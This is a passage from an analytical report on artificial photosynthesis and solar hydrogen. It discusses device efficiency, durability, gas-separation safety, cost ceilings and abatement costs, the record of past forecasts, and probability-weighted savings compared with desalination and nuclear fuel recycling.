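| Perovskite cell in a nickel casing | 123 cm² | 8.5% | 72 hours for the main electrode |
| Perovskite–silicon cell | – | 20.8% | current fell to 60% after 102 hours |
| SunHydrogen module | 100 cm² | over 10% | preliminary tests |
| Solar cells wired to an electrolyser, Germany | 64 cm² | 26% | 107 hours without visible decline |

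The bismuth vanadate leaf lost two-thirds of its efficiency when its makers enlarged it. Part of the drop may come from testing the large version outdoors instead of under a lamp. But large electrodes are also harder to make without flaws, and the current has to travel further through them. The Korean group avoided these problems by building its module from one-square-centimetre electrodes. Its paper, *Scalable and durable module-sized artificial leaf* (2025), says that combining such an efficiency with durability and a practical size remains a challenge.

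SunHydrogen, an American company, may be the closest to combining them. In August 2026 it announced a solar-to-hydrogen efficiency above 10% for 100-square-centimetre modules tested at another company's laboratory, according to pv magazine's *U.S. startup exceeds 10% solar-to-hydrogen efficiency with 100 cm² module* (2026). It is aiming for nearly 15% and has made a module of 1.92 square metres. The 10% applies to the small modules, though, and the bismuth vanadate leaf lost much of its efficiency when it was enlarged.

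Artificial photosynthesis falls further short of industry's needs in lifetime than in efficiency. Atwater says that generators of liquid solar fuel would have to work for up to 100,000 hours. Commercial electrolysers typically last 40,000 to 60,000 hours. In the laboratory, Domen's strontium titanate kept its efficiency for 1,600 hours of continuous simulated sunlight, which is impressive for this field but less than 2% of Atwater's figure. *Research and Developments of Heterogeneous Catalytic Technologies* reports that the catalyst sheets deteriorated outdoors in winter.

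Judgements of durability also depend on how a group prepared its material. *From Loss Diagnosis to Rational Design* (2026) calls bismuth vanadate's stability excellent, while Liu and colleagues call the plain material's stability very poor. Their electrode lasted 520 hours with an iron oxyhydroxide coating, so the coating probably explains much of the disagreement.

Cheap, long-lasting oxides tend to use too little sunlight, while semiconductors that use more tend to be expensive or fragile. No law of physics requires this trade-off, so a new material could avoid it. Talebkeikhah and colleagues argue that researchers should put more effort into improving known materials than into looking for new ones. Strontium titanate supports their view, since chemists had studied it for decades before better crystals and catalysts made it work almost perfectly in ultraviolet light. But no such improvement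 has yet produced similar results with visible light, which carries far more of the sun's energy.

### Keeping hydrogen and oxygen apart

Particles that make both gases in the same place release a mixture of two parts hydrogen to one part oxygen, which a spark can detonate. Domen's group deliberately ignited this mixture in different parts of its equipment. In a soft plastic tube 100 metres long and 1 centimetre wide, the flame travelled at 2,800 metres a second but left the tube undamaged. Rigid boxes and cylinders could burst violently even when they held only a few hundred cubic centimetres. The group therefore used thin gaps and narrow tubes wherever it could, and the array ran for about three years without an accidental explosion.

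Soft containers also did not explode destructively in the tests, which is encouraging for plastic bag designs. But the tests used small parts, so they are weak evidence about the much larger volume of gas in a bag measuring 300 by 12 metres.

The operator still has to separate the hydrogen from the oxygen. Domen's group pumped the mixture through hollow plastic fibres that let hydrogen pass about ten times as easily as oxygen. The resulting gas was more than 92% hydrogen, but about 27% of the hydrogen stayed behind. Gas of that purity can still explode, because hydrogen becomes explosive when it contains more than about 5% oxygen. A catalyst can remove the remaining oxygen by combining it with some of the hydrogen. If the gas was 8% oxygen, this would use up about a sixth of the recovered hydrogen. About 60% of the original hydrogen would be left, and the array's peak efficiency would fall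 from 0.76% to about 0.46%, before counting the electricity for the pumps. These were early tests, and better filters should reduce the losses.

Photoelectrochemical cells can avoid the mixture with a membrane between the electrodes that lets charged particles through but holds back most of the gas. The membrane adds cost and electrical resistance, and it has to work over the whole area of the device. The Korean module doesn't have one yet. Its electrodes sit side by side in the same liquid, and a post about the work, *Scalable photoelectrochemical mini-module*, lists gas separation among the remaining problems.

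Particle systems with two containers also need a membrane that lets the dissolved electron carriers through. Hisatomi and colleagues estimate that leakage across the membrane can be limited to only about 2% of the gas if the water contains enough of the carrier. Pressure makes this harder, because the hydrogen side produces twice as much gas as the oxygen side and can push water containing gas across the membrane.

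### Why fuel from carbon dioxide is harder

A device that makes carbon-based fuel also has to take electrons from water, so it has most of the problems of one that makes hydrogen, plus several that come from using carbon dioxide.

One limit is selectivity, the share of the current that makes the desired product. Two electrons can turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, but methanol needs six and ethylene twelve, and the reaction can stop or branch off at many points. Protons in the water also compete for the same electrons and form hydrogen. Copper is the most important catalyst for products with two or more carbon atoms, but it usually makes a mixture, and separating mixtures is among the most expensive steps in chemical manufacturing. Copper particles can also change shape during the reaction, which alters the products.

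A device can be selective, making almost entirely one product, and still be inefficient. Hisatomi and colleagues describe a sheet whose product was about 97% formate, a simple one-carbon compound, but which stored only 0.08% of the sunlight. A version 20 times larger stored 0.06%. Another sheet fed hydrogen to bacteria that turned carbon dioxide into acetate, the main ingredient of vinegar, with an efficiency of 0.7%. Bacteria can repair themselves and multiply, but the oxygen the sheet produces harms this species.

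In June 2026 a team led by Yale University reported an artificial leaf that makes methanol at 0.8% efficiency, 32 times the previous record for an artificial leaf that makes alcohol, according to the Chinese news report *人造“叶片”模拟光合作用高效制甲醇* (刘, 2026). Its catalyst sits on carbon nanotubes, which deliver electrons quickly enough to complete all six steps of the reaction. Its efficiency is still slightly below the roughly 1% of sunlight that Atwater says plants store.

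Supplying the carbon dioxide is also difficult. Little of it dissolves in water, about one molecule for every 1,500 of water, so a submerged catalyst soon runs short. Many newer designs feed it in as a gas through a porous electrode, but some of the gas escapes through the membrane without reacting.

Most experiments use pure carbon dioxide. Air contains so little that a facility would have to process about 1,500 tonnes of air to collect one tonne of carbon dioxide, even if it captured all of it. Factory exhaust contains much more, but burning fuel made from it releases carbon that came from the factory. The fuel is close to carbon-neutral only if its carbon came from the air, either directly or through plants.

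Making the fuel in two steps may be easier. Domen's group connected its water-splitting panels to a gas filter and a reactor that combined the hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make methane. The system ran automatically outdoors for three days, and the methane was good enough to power a small engine. Atwater describes a different pair of reactors. One makes ethylene from carbon dioxide, and the other uses the sun's heat to join ethylene molecules into longer ones. The second reactor has made molecules with four and six carbon atoms, and the aim is a mixture like jet fuel.

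A reactor that combines hydrogen with carbon dioxide works equally well whether the hydrogen comes from artificial photosynthesis or an electrolyser. If this turns out to be the easiest way to make jet fuel, artificial photosynthesis will have to compete mainly on the price of its hydrogen.

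## What solar fuels would cost, and how past forecasts for them turned out

Hydrogen made from natural gas usually costs $1 to $2 a kilogram, so a solar device can compete on price only if its equipment is very cheap. Nobody yet sells hydrogen made by artificial photosynthesis, so every cost given here for a direct device comes from a model.

### The most a square metre can cost

A very sunny site receives about 2,000 kWh of sunlight per square metre a year. A device with 10% efficiency stores 200 kWh of it as roughly 6 kg of hydrogen, worth $12 at $2 a kilogram. An investor should pay no more for the device than its future income is worth today:

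ceiling = price × yearly output × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r

Here r is the discount rate and n is the lifetime in years. At 8% over ten years, the ceiling is about $80 per square metre. That has to cover the light absorber, catalysts, casing, pipes, gas treatment, land and installation, with nothing left for running costs. If annual upkeep cost 3% of the purchase price, the ceiling would fall to $67.

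| Efficiency | Lasts 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $5 | $8 | $12 |
| 5% | $6 | $24 | $40 | $59 |
| 10% | $11 | $48 | $81 | $118 |
| 20% | $22 | $96 | $161 | $236 |

Doubling a device's efficiency doubles the ceiling, but extending its lifetime from ten years to twenty raises the ceiling by less than half, because discounting reduces the value of later income. Extending the lifetime from one year to five, however, more than quadruples the ceiling, and most laboratory devices have run for weeks at best.

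An ordinary solar farm costs roughly $100 to $150 per square metre of panel, which is already more than $80, and it doesn't have to collect gas. It can recover that cost because its panels convert more than a fifth of the sunlight into electricity and last about 30 years. By contrast, the 100-square-metre Japanese array would earn about $1 per square metre in total, given its estimated average efficiency of 0.35% and a three-year life.

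The best semiconductors are far too expensive to spread over a field. *Advanced pathways for hydrogen production* (Chou, Acevedo and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 34 experts who met in 2024. The experts put the cost of stacked cells like those in the record devices at $18,000 per square metre, compared with perhaps $30 for perovskite cells. A device with 20% efficiency and a ten-year life would need lenses that concentrate sunlight more than a hundredfold to bring the cost of the stacked cells alone under the ceiling.

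### What the cost studies assume

Published estimates for direct devices range from under $2 to about $12 a kilogram, mainly because some are for existing devices and others are for hypothetical ones.

Cost estimates based on demonstrated performance are high and have hardly fallen. In *A comparative technoeconomic analysis of renewable hydrogen production using solar energy*, Shaner, Atwater and colleagues (2016) estimated that a direct plant with 9.8% efficiency would cost $293 per square metre and produce hydrogen at $11.40 a kilogram. Hydrogen from solar panels with an electrolyser would cost $12.10 a kilogram. They concluded that no combination of advances then demonstrated could make solar hydrogen as cheap as hydrogen from fossil fuels. Ten years later, Chou and colleagues estimate $9 to $10 a kilogram for integrated devices without concentrated light and $12 for particles.

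The low estimates assume particles that nobody has made. In 2013, Pinaud and colleagues estimated that hydrogen made by particles suspended in water would cost $2 to $4. *Levelized cost and carbon intensity of solar hydrogen production from water electrolysis* (Collins, Acevedo and colleagues, 2025) gives $1.89 for a newer design, in which plastic cylinders float on a shallow pond. Particles in the cylinders make hydrogen, and others in the pond make oxygen. The reactor's materials cost only about $7 per square metre.

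This design largely avoids the lifetime problem, because the operator replaces the particles and keeps the pond. The particles for a square metre cost about 50 cents, so making them last longer than a year hardly lowers the price of the hydrogen. Efficiency affects the price much more. The $1.89 estimate assumes 10% efficiency, while the best outdoor result for particles that make the two gases separately is about 1.2%. The estimate also assumes a plant making 50 tonnes a day. At one tonne a day, the hydrogen would cost about $7.50.

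Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they used iron oxide and titanium dioxide as stand-ins for particles still to be developed, and that the transparent membrane the plant needs is not yet sold in bulk. Even if everything worked, the plant would take 16 years to produce as much energy as went into it. Their estimate justifies building and testing a small pond, but it is a poor basis for a national hydrogen price.

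Combining the solar cells and catalysts more tightly does not necessarily save money. *Comparative techno-economic analysis of different PV-assisted direct solar hydrogen generation systems* (Sharma, Longden and colleagues, 2023) compared three modules built around silicon solar cells. The most integrated one, with catalysts coated directly onto the cells, was the most expensive, because the owner has to replace the whole module when the catalyst wears out. The cheapest kept the cells and catalysts apart and made hydrogen for $6.35 a kilogram.

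Ordinary panels with a separate electrolyser were slightly cheaper still, although Sharma and colleagues applied a higher discount rate to the direct designs (8% against 5.75%) because these were unproven. Within the range of plausible component costs, the best direct design could be from 28% cheaper to 22% more expensive. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *Renewable hydrogen production*, had also found ordinary panels and an electrolyser cheaper, at $6.22.

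### Hydrogen from electrolysers and from gas

The price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity varies widely between countries. Joule Post's *Green Hydrogen Price per kg by Country Drops to US$2.25 in China* (2026) gives a production cost of $2.25 to $2.68 a kilogram for Chinese projects connected directly to their power source. An Indian auction for a 25-year contract settled at $4.60, and a model of American supply averages $7.50. These figures are not strictly comparable because they measure different things, and many of the projects use wind as well as solar power. For solar panels alone, pv magazine's *Solar hydrogen could be produced at 4.23$/kg in Saudi Arabia* reports a modelled cost of $4.23.

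Much of the difference comes from the price of the electrolyser. The IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2025 Assumptions annex* (2025) gives an installed cost of $2,000 to $2,600 per kilowatt for the world in 2024 and $600 to $1,200 for China. The table uses the middle of each range and the annex's efficiencies and upkeep costs. Its other assumptions are electricity at 3 cents per kWh, an 8% discount rate, a 20-year life and an electrolyser running 31% of the time, which is typical when solar panels supply all the power.

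| Electrolyser | Equipment and upkeep, $ per kg | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2024 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| World, 2030 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| China, 2024 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| China, 2030 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Adding wind power can double the hours an electrolyser runs, which would bring the Chinese figure for 2024 down to about $3. Cheaper finance and electricity could account for the rest of the gap to $2.25.

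Developers of direct devices therefore have to beat the price electrolysers will have reached by the time their devices are ready. Sharma and colleagues calculated that the catalysts, membrane and related parts of their best direct module would have to cost 10% less to match the electrolysers of 2023, and 38% less if electrolysers became as cheap as the IEA then expected by 2050. Cheaper solar panels don't help a direct device catch up, because they lower the cost of the wired system too.

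Clean hydrogen, the rival to solar fuels, doesn't always improve on schedule. DevelopmentAid's *Clean hydrogen growth slows but expansion continues* reports that the IEA's 2025 review found a wider cost gap between clean and conventional hydrogen, because gas had become cheaper and inflation had raised the price of electrolysers. That review lowered its estimate of how much clean hydrogen announced projects could produce by 2030 from 49 to 37 million tonnes a year. IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026) lowered the estimate again, to 27 million, of which only about 6 million is committed or has a strong chance of starting on time. Clean hydrogen output in 2025 was almost 1 million tonnes, while total hydrogen use was more than 100 million.

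The price of gas-based hydrogen also changes. The conflict in the Middle East has pushed up gas prices in 2026, but the IEA expects investors to change their plans only if prices stay high for a long time. By 2030, the IEA expects northern China to make renewable hydrogen for less than $2 and the best European sites to reach about $3.50, according to GH2's *IEA Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026). GH2, which promotes green hydrogen, adds that hydrogen made from gas with carbon capture could in theory cost just over $1 where gas is plentiful.

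### From price to abatement cost

Making a kilogram of hydrogen from gas emits 9 to 10 kg of carbon dioxide. If the gas-based hydrogen costs $1.50 and emits 9.5 kg, the abatement cost of replacing it is

(price of clean hydrogen − $1.50) / 0.0095 tonnes

Avoiding a tonne of emissions with clean hydrogen costs about $370 when the hydrogen is $5 a kilogram, and about $50 when it is $2. Each dollar off the price of a kilogram lowers that cost by $105.

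| Source of hydrogen | $ per kg | Abatement cost, $ per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Particles, present performance | 12 | 1,100 |
| Integrated direct devices | 9–10 | 790–890 |
| Renewable power, United States (model) | 7.50 | 630 |
| Renewable power, India (auction) | 4.60 | 330 |
| Renewable power, China | 2.25–2.68 | 80–120 |
| Floating-cylinder ponds at 10% efficiency (hypothetical) | 1.89 | 40 |

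The EPA's estimate of $230 in harm per tonne of CO2 would justify paying up to about $3.70 a kilogram for clean hydrogen. Chinese renewable hydrogen already costs less than that, but hydrogen from devices that make it directly from sunlight would cost far more at their present performance.

These figures exclude the emissions from building and running the clean plant. Collins and colleagues estimate 1.15 kg of carbon dioxide per kilogram of hydrogen for their pond, which would raise its abatement cost from $40 to about $47 a tonne. Most Chinese hydrogen is made from coal, which emits about twice as much as making it from gas, so replacing it costs less per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided than the table shows.

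The saving from a breakthrough depends on the cost of the next-best clean option. A direct device that made hydrogen for $2 a kilogram would save only about $26 per tonne of carbon dioxide if electrolysers already made it for $2.25, but more than $300 if they still made it for $5.

### Which emissions solar fuels could reach

The simplest customers for solar hydrogen are factories that already use hydrogen. Making a kilogram of hydrogen now emits 9.5 kg of carbon dioxide, so making the world's 100 million tonnes a year emits about 950 million tonnes, or 2.5% of energy-related emissions. Ammonia, mostly for fertiliser, takes 34 million tonnes of that hydrogen, methanol 16 million, and oil refineries most of the rest. A fertiliser plant could switch with few other changes unless it makes urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, which contains carbon. Urea makers now use carbon dioxide left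 over from producing hydrogen and would have to find another supply.

Fertiliser causes about 1% of energy-related emissions, steel 7%, aviation 2.5% and shipping 2%. Together they cause about an eighth of the total, but the opportunity for solar fuels is smaller because, for example, recycled steel needs no hydrogen and batteries can power short ferry routes.

Steel is the largest of these and the one where hydrogen has the most trouble competing on price. Hydrogen can replace the coal that strips oxygen from iron ore, but the furnace costs more, and the process needs more electricity and ore. The IEA found that a steelmaker would have to be paid to take the hydrogen to match the cost of a coal-fired blast furnace. Even free hydrogen would therefore need a carbon price or a subsidy to compete. Making a tonne of steel takes roughly 55 kg of hydrogen and avoids about two tonnes of carbon dioxide,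 so cutting the hydrogen price by $1 per kg lowers the abatement cost by only about $28 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

The abatement cost for jet fuel depends much more strongly on the price of hydrogen. A kilogram of synthetic fuel needs at least 0.43 kg of hydrogen and 3.1 kg of carbon dioxide. If carbon dioxide captured from the air costs $100 a tonne and ordinary jet fuel costs 80 cents a kilogram (both figures are illustrative), the abatement cost is about $120 a tonne with hydrogen at $2 a kilogram and $530 with hydrogen at $5. These figures exclude the cost of the reactor that combines the hydrogen and carbon dioxide. Ships could burn ammonia or methanol, but these fuels need different engines and tanks, so the hydrogen would have to be cheap enough to offset the cost of that equipment.

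The IEA found that, without policy support, buyers in most industries and regions would lose money if they paid more than $2 a kilogram for hydrogen. It also estimates that about 45% of the clean hydrogen needed by 2035 in its scenario for net-zero emissions by 2050 would cut emissions for less than $250 a tonne. Nearly two-thirds of that hydrogen would be in China. A cheap solar fuel would therefore be most useful elsewhere, in sunny countries where electrolysis is still expensive.

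### A century of forecasts

The Italian chemist Giacomo Ciamician gave the first famous forecast of solar fuels in a 1912 lecture in New York. He imagined deserts covered in glass tubes, where "industrial colonies without smoke and without smokestacks" would make fuels and chemicals as plants do. He gave no date or price, so nobody can score the forecast strictly. Solar equipment now covers large areas of desert, but it makes electricity rather than fuels or chemicals.

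When Daniel Nocera announced his catalyst in 2008, another researcher said it was probably solar power's biggest discovery of the century, according to The New Republic. Nocera hoped that within ten years people would run their homes on solar panels by day and on stored hydrogen at night. By 2018 home energy storage was growing, but it used lithium batteries.

Daniel Nocera founded a company, Sun Catalytix, to sell his water-splitting technology, and in 2011 his group at MIT presented an "artificial leaf", a coated silicon cell that split water without wires at about 2.5% efficiency. At that efficiency, a device lasting ten years could cost no more than about $20 per square metre to break even on hydrogen sold at $2 a kilogram. At the time, solar panels alone cost roughly ten times as much. The company soon put the leaf aside to work on large batteries, and Lockheed Martin bought it in 2014.

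A 2017 list of ten emerging technologies, edited by DiChristina and Meyerson, included a later system that Nocera had built at Harvard with Pamela Silver, in which bacteria turned hydrogen and carbon dioxide into liquid fuel. According to the list, the system was about 10% efficient and Nocera was discussing partnerships with several companies. The system ran on electricity, so the 10% figure assumes a good solar panel. Related bacteria that make fertiliser led to a start-up, Kula Bio, but the fuel has not reached the market.

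The US government made a larger investment in 2010, when it gave $122 million over five years to a new research hub, the Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis, led by the California Institute of Technology. The hub's goal was to demonstrate a device that made fuel ten times as efficiently as crops and that industry could manufacture. In 2015 its researchers reported a cell that stayed above 10% efficiency for more than 40 hours. The cell met the efficiency goal, but it used gallium arsenide and had an area of about a square centimetre. The government then funded the hub for five more years, with a smaller budget and a focus on carbon dioxide, and the hub closed in 2020 without a product.

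Japan has a similar record. A national programme that began in 2012 aimed for 10% efficiency within ten years, but its best-known result, the 100-square-metre array, peaked at 0.76%. The array was still an achievement, because no other group had run anything so large.

Forecasts of efficiency in small cells have been fairly accurate, but forecasts of products have failed. The targets rewarded progress that a laboratory can make on a square-centimetre cell. *The 2022 Solar Fuels Roadmap* (Segev, Kibsgaard and colleagues, 2022) noted steady progress in efficiency but listed durability, larger sizes and acceptable cost among the unsolved challenges. The forecasts considered here are well-known cases, so they can't give a fair success rate. None included a probability, and only the research programmes set a measurable target with a deadline.

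### Japan's plan for 2030 and 2040

In September 2025, Japan's environment ministry published a new roadmap, which Keiichiro Asao, then the minister, describes in *From Japan to the world*. The roadmap aims for partial use of artificial photosynthesis by 2030 and mass production of basic materials and high-value substances by 2040. "Partial use" could mean a demonstration plant or a few kilograms of perfume ingredients, so the 2030 goal will be easy to declare met. Asao's own test, ethanol that costs no more than fossil fuel, is much harder to meet.

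Asao also suggests that Japan could bring commercial use forward from 2040 to 2035 by spending about ¥1 trillion ($6.8 billion) a year, which he compares with the cost of the Apollo moon programme. The best-known existing support comes from the national Green Innovation Fund, which set aside up to about ¥126 billion over roughly a decade for making plastics with less fossil carbon. Hydrogen from light-absorbing particles is one of several technologies sharing that money. Even if it received all of it, the yearly sum would be little more than 1% of what Asao proposes.

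Japanese experts expect the technology later than the first goal implies. Gamo, Ogura and Kuroki (2023), in *カーボンニュートラルに資する基盤的科学技術の将来展望*, report a survey of 790 specialists on technologies for carbon neutrality. The median answer was that using sunlight to split water and recycle carbon dioxide would work technically in 2036 and come into use in Japan in 2037 or later. About half of the respondents expected it later still, or never. Dates in earlier Japanese surveys often slipped, so 2037 is better read as an optimistic date than as a central one. The 2036 date refers only to laboratory performance good enough to make development look feasible, which falls far short of producing a cheap fuel.

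### Can direct devices still win?

Chou and colleagues make a serious case that devices that make hydrogen directly from sunlight can compete with electrolysers. An electrolyser uses more than 50 kWh for each kilogram of hydrogen, so even at 3 cents per kWh the electricity costs over $1.50. That leaves less than 50 cents for everything else if the hydrogen is to sell for $2 a kilogram. A direct device has almost no electricity bill and needs no grid connection. It also leaves new solar and wind power for cars, heating and industry, where replacing fossil fuels usually avoids more emissions per kWh than making hydrogen does. If a company could roll out light-absorbing sheets or fill plastic ponds for less than a solar farm costs, it could undercut any electrolyser.

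Making hydrogen directly from sunlight still involves the cost of collecting that light, which a solar farm recovers through the price of its power. A direct device has an advantage only if its collecting area costs less per kilogram of hydrogen, and that area also has to carry water and gas. Chou and colleagues cite an analysis in which integrated devices under concentrated light would need more than 40% efficiency to reach $2 a kilogram, while even the outdoor record for wired devices is 26%. They also start from an electrolysis cost above $6 a kilogram, which is well out of date for China.

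The case against direct devices is that solar panels wired to electrolysers have already beaten them. In *Pathways to electrochemical solar-hydrogen technologies* (2018), Ardo, Fernandez Rivas and colleagues concluded that wired systems were the only economically plausible option in the short term, and only for niche uses. Since then, companies have installed more than 4 gigawatts of electrolysers worldwide, though not all of them run on solar power. Chou and colleagues want more research on direct devices, but still expect panels wired straight to a small electrolysis cell to be the first to make hydrogen for $2 a kilogram. They put the present cost with that setup at $4 to $6.

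On present evidence, wired systems have overtaken photoelectrochemical cells, which are expensive and short-lived. Each fall in the price of solar panels helps wired systems at least as much as it helps the cells. Particles are also unlikely to succeed, but they are a better bet than the cells because a pond could be far cheaper than a solar farm. They would need to become about eight times as efficient outdoors without becoming expensive, and keep working for months in water that collects dust and algae. A pilot pond that held even 5% efficiency for a year would be stronger evidence for particles than another record on a fingernail-sized cell.

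## How likely each breakthrough is and how much it would save

A pilot pond that held 5% efficiency for a year would be good news for solar fuels, but it would not yet make cutting emissions cheaper. The technology would still have to cost less than its best rival, and companies would have to build a lot of it in time. The saving would then depend on how many tonnes of carbon dioxide it avoided and how much it lowered the cost of avoiding each tonne.

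### A chain of conditions

These conditions can be multiplied together:

expected yearly saving = P(works) × P(beats its rival | works) × P(built in time | works and beats its rival) × tonnes avoided a year × saving per tonne

The vertical bar means "given that". The saving per tonne is how much less the new technology costs than the next-cheapest clean option. If nobody would otherwise avoid the tonne, the saving is the harm the tonne would do minus the cost of avoiding it.

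The probability of each step has to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. The one-in-sixteen chance calculated earlier for Steven Chu's four hydrogen-car breakthroughs assumes that they are independent and that each has a 50% chance. But one success often makes the next more likely by attracting money and talent. If the first breakthrough raised the chance of each later one to 80%, the chance of all four would be 0.5 × 0.8³, or about one in four.

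Assuming independence can also make a technology look too promising. Suppose half of all candidate materials for a solar-fuel device last ten years outdoors, and half absorb enough sunlight. If these properties were independent, a quarter of the materials would have both. But if only a fifth of the long-lasting materials absorb enough sunlight, the true share is 10%. Artificial photosynthesis has roughly this problem, because its longer-lasting materials tend to absorb less light.

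Breaking a forecast into many steps tends to make the final probability too low, because people seldom raise the probabilities of later steps enough to reflect the success of earlier ones. Trancik and colleagues also warn that for some technologies nobody can give reliable probabilities. The estimates below are therefore most useful for finding out which inputs matter.

### Artificial photosynthesis in 2050

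All the inputs in this table are illustrative judgements. They cover devices that make hydrogen directly from sunlight, but not solar panels wired to electrolysers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works outdoors for years at about 10% efficiency | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Then beats electrolysers on cost | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Then reaches mass production in time | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| **Chance of all three** | 0.2% | 3% | 21% |
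| Hydrogen made in 2050, million tonnes | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Carbon dioxide avoided, million tonnes | 48 | 190 | 475 |
| Saving per tonne of carbon dioxide | $26 | $79 | $158 |
| Yearly saving if it succeeds | $1.25 billion | $15 billion | $75 billion |
| **Expected yearly saving** | $2.5 million | $450 million | $16 billion |

The middle figure for the first step is only 30% because the best outdoor result for particles that make the two gases separately is 1.2%, and Japan's last ten-year programme aimed for 10% but peaked at 0.76%. The second step is harder because the rival keeps improving. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, Meng and colleagues' comparison included two types of electrolyser, and most of the technologies in it became cheaper than forecast. Inflation has since raised electrolyser costs, so the pattern may not continue.

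The savings per tonne correspond to hydrogen that is 25 cents, 75 cents and $1.50 a kilogram cheaper than the next-best clean hydrogen. The high case for volume, 50 million tonnes of hydrogen, is very ambitious. That much hydrogen holds about 1,650 billion kWh, or roughly 1% of the energy the world now uses. New energy sources have taken 25 years on the market to reach that share, so a device first sold in 2035 would have to spread much faster than most earlier sources did.

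Volume varies more than any other single input, by a factor of ten, and depends mostly on how early sales begin. But the three probabilities combined vary by a factor of about 100.

The average saving is higher than the middle column shows, because the high case is so much larger than the others. If each input has a 25% chance of its low value, 50% of its middle value and 25% of its high value, the average is about $730 million a year when the inputs vary independently and about $4.2 billion a year when they all rise and fall together. They probably move together to some extent, since a very cheap device would also sell sooner and in larger numbers.

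A 3% chance is well below the base rate of 10% to 25% suggested earlier for breakthroughs in general. A lower chance is reasonable because the device must overtake a product already on sale, but the gap may also arise because multiplying a long chain of probabilities tends to give too low an estimate. With a 10% chance and the other middle inputs, the expected saving would be $1.5 billion a year. Even the 21% chance in the high case is below the 38% that justified waiting in the earlier worked example at a 3% discount rate.

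By the same arithmetic, a research programme that raised the chance of success from 3% to 10% would add about $1 billion a year to the expected saving from 2050. Over thirty years, at a 3% discount rate, that is worth about $10 billion today. Asao proposed spending $6.8 billion a year, so the climate savings would justify about a year and a half of his programme. This rough estimate excludes any useful chemicals or better electrolysers the programme might also produce.

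### Desalination and the fuel cycle

Reverse osmosis is already in commercial use, so the probability to estimate is that it will get cheaper faster than its past trend. The trend alone would cut the price of water from the Hassyan plant by about 7 cents per cubic metre by 2050. The estimates assume that a breakthrough would save a further 3, 6 or 10 cents per cubic metre, on 50, 100 or 200 billion cubic metres a year. The largest saving, on top of the trend, would bring Hassyan's price down to about 20 cents, close to the lowest it seems likely to go.

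Recycling nuclear fuel would save little or nothing directly, because reprocessing costs about as much as the uranium it replaces, or more. For it to save more indirectly, a closed cycle has to work on an industrial scale (20%, 40% or 70%), the reduction in waste has to change laws or votes (2%, 10% or 30%), and companies then have to build more reactors by 2050 because of it (10%, 20% or 50%). The extra 10, 50 or 200 gigawatts of capacity would replace gas plants and save $0, $50 or $150 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

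| | Chance by 2050 | Yearly saving if it succeeds | Expected yearly saving | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial photosynthesis | 0.2% / 3% / 21% | $1.25 / $15 / $75 billion | $2.5 million / $450 million / $16 billion | Volume by 2050 |
| Desalination | 2% / 10% / 30% | $1.5 / $6 / $20 billion | $30 million / $600 million / $6 billion | Chance that building costs beat the trend |
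| Nuclear fuel cycle | 0.04% / 0.8% / 10.5% | $0 / $8 / $95 billion | $0 / $63 million / $10 billion | Cost of building reactors |

Almost all the saving from desalination would go to people who buy water. If the breakthrough also cut energy use by 0.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, it would avoid at most 18 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the middle case, and less as grids get cleaner.

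For the fuel cycle, any saving depends on the cost of construction. Lazard's estimate implies a cost of $310 per tonne, which exceeds the $230 of harm that a tonne does, so a new American reactor would save nothing, however popular it was. The US Energy Information Administration's lower cost without the rule on gas plants implies $80 per tonne, which leaves a benefit of $150. A country that learned to build reactors cheaply would gain most of this benefit without recycling any fuel.

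### What experts and governments expect

Expert surveys and official roadmaps mostly give dates for these technologies instead of probabilities. Several of the dates come from *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), the first results of a Delphi survey by Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP). Between 52 and 143 experts answered each question listed here. The last row comes from the survey of 790 specialists by Gamo, Ogura and Kuroki. The years are medians.

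| Technology | Works technically, anywhere | In use in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse osmosis with half the pumping energy | 2030 | 2032 |
| Fuels from clean hydrogen and carbon dioxide captured from the air | 2035 | 2039 |
| Fast breeder reactors with a fuel cycle | 2038 | 2047 |
| Affordable uranium from seawater | 2039 | 2044 |
| Using accelerators to transmute nuclear waste | 2041 | 2044 |
| Splitting water and recycling carbon dioxide with sunlight | 2036 | 2037 or later |

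Forecasts need to be checked against physics. The reverse-osmosis forecast gives a date for halving energy use, but for seawater at 50% recovery that would cut the membrane step from today's 1.92 kWh to 0.96 kWh, below the ideal minimum of 1.04. The target may be achievable for less salty water, and the question was not specifically about seawater.

The experts also expected affordable uranium from the sea three years before fast breeders. If that order is right, there would be much less reason to build breeders by the time they reached the market, since their main advantage is saving uranium. The breeder date fits the hopes of a government working group, which the Atomic Energy Society of Japan (AESJ, 2024) reports would like to see a fast reactor start operating around the middle of the century. Either date leaves Japan almost no time to build a fleet by 2050, which supports the low probabilities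 for that step, although Russia and China could move sooner.

Half of the experts expected solar water splitting to work technically by 2036, but they may have meant only in the laboratory, so this median date doesn't imply a 50% chance of a useful product by then.

Past surveys give a rough correction. In 2011 the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research institute, reported how many of the predicted technologies existed about twenty years after each survey. For the first survey, 28% were fully realised and another 36% partly. For the fifth, only 10% were fully realised and 58% partly. The 10% may be low partly because some of the fifth survey's topics were not yet due, but a partly realised technology seldom replaces much fossil fuel. The 10% falls between the middle (3%) and high (21%) estimates for artificial photosynthesis.

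NISTEP's dates are now seven years old. The institute published a newer survey in March 2026, but none of the three technologies is among the survey's five most important topics, which concern battery recycling, floods, weather forecasting and computer security (小岩井, 2026).

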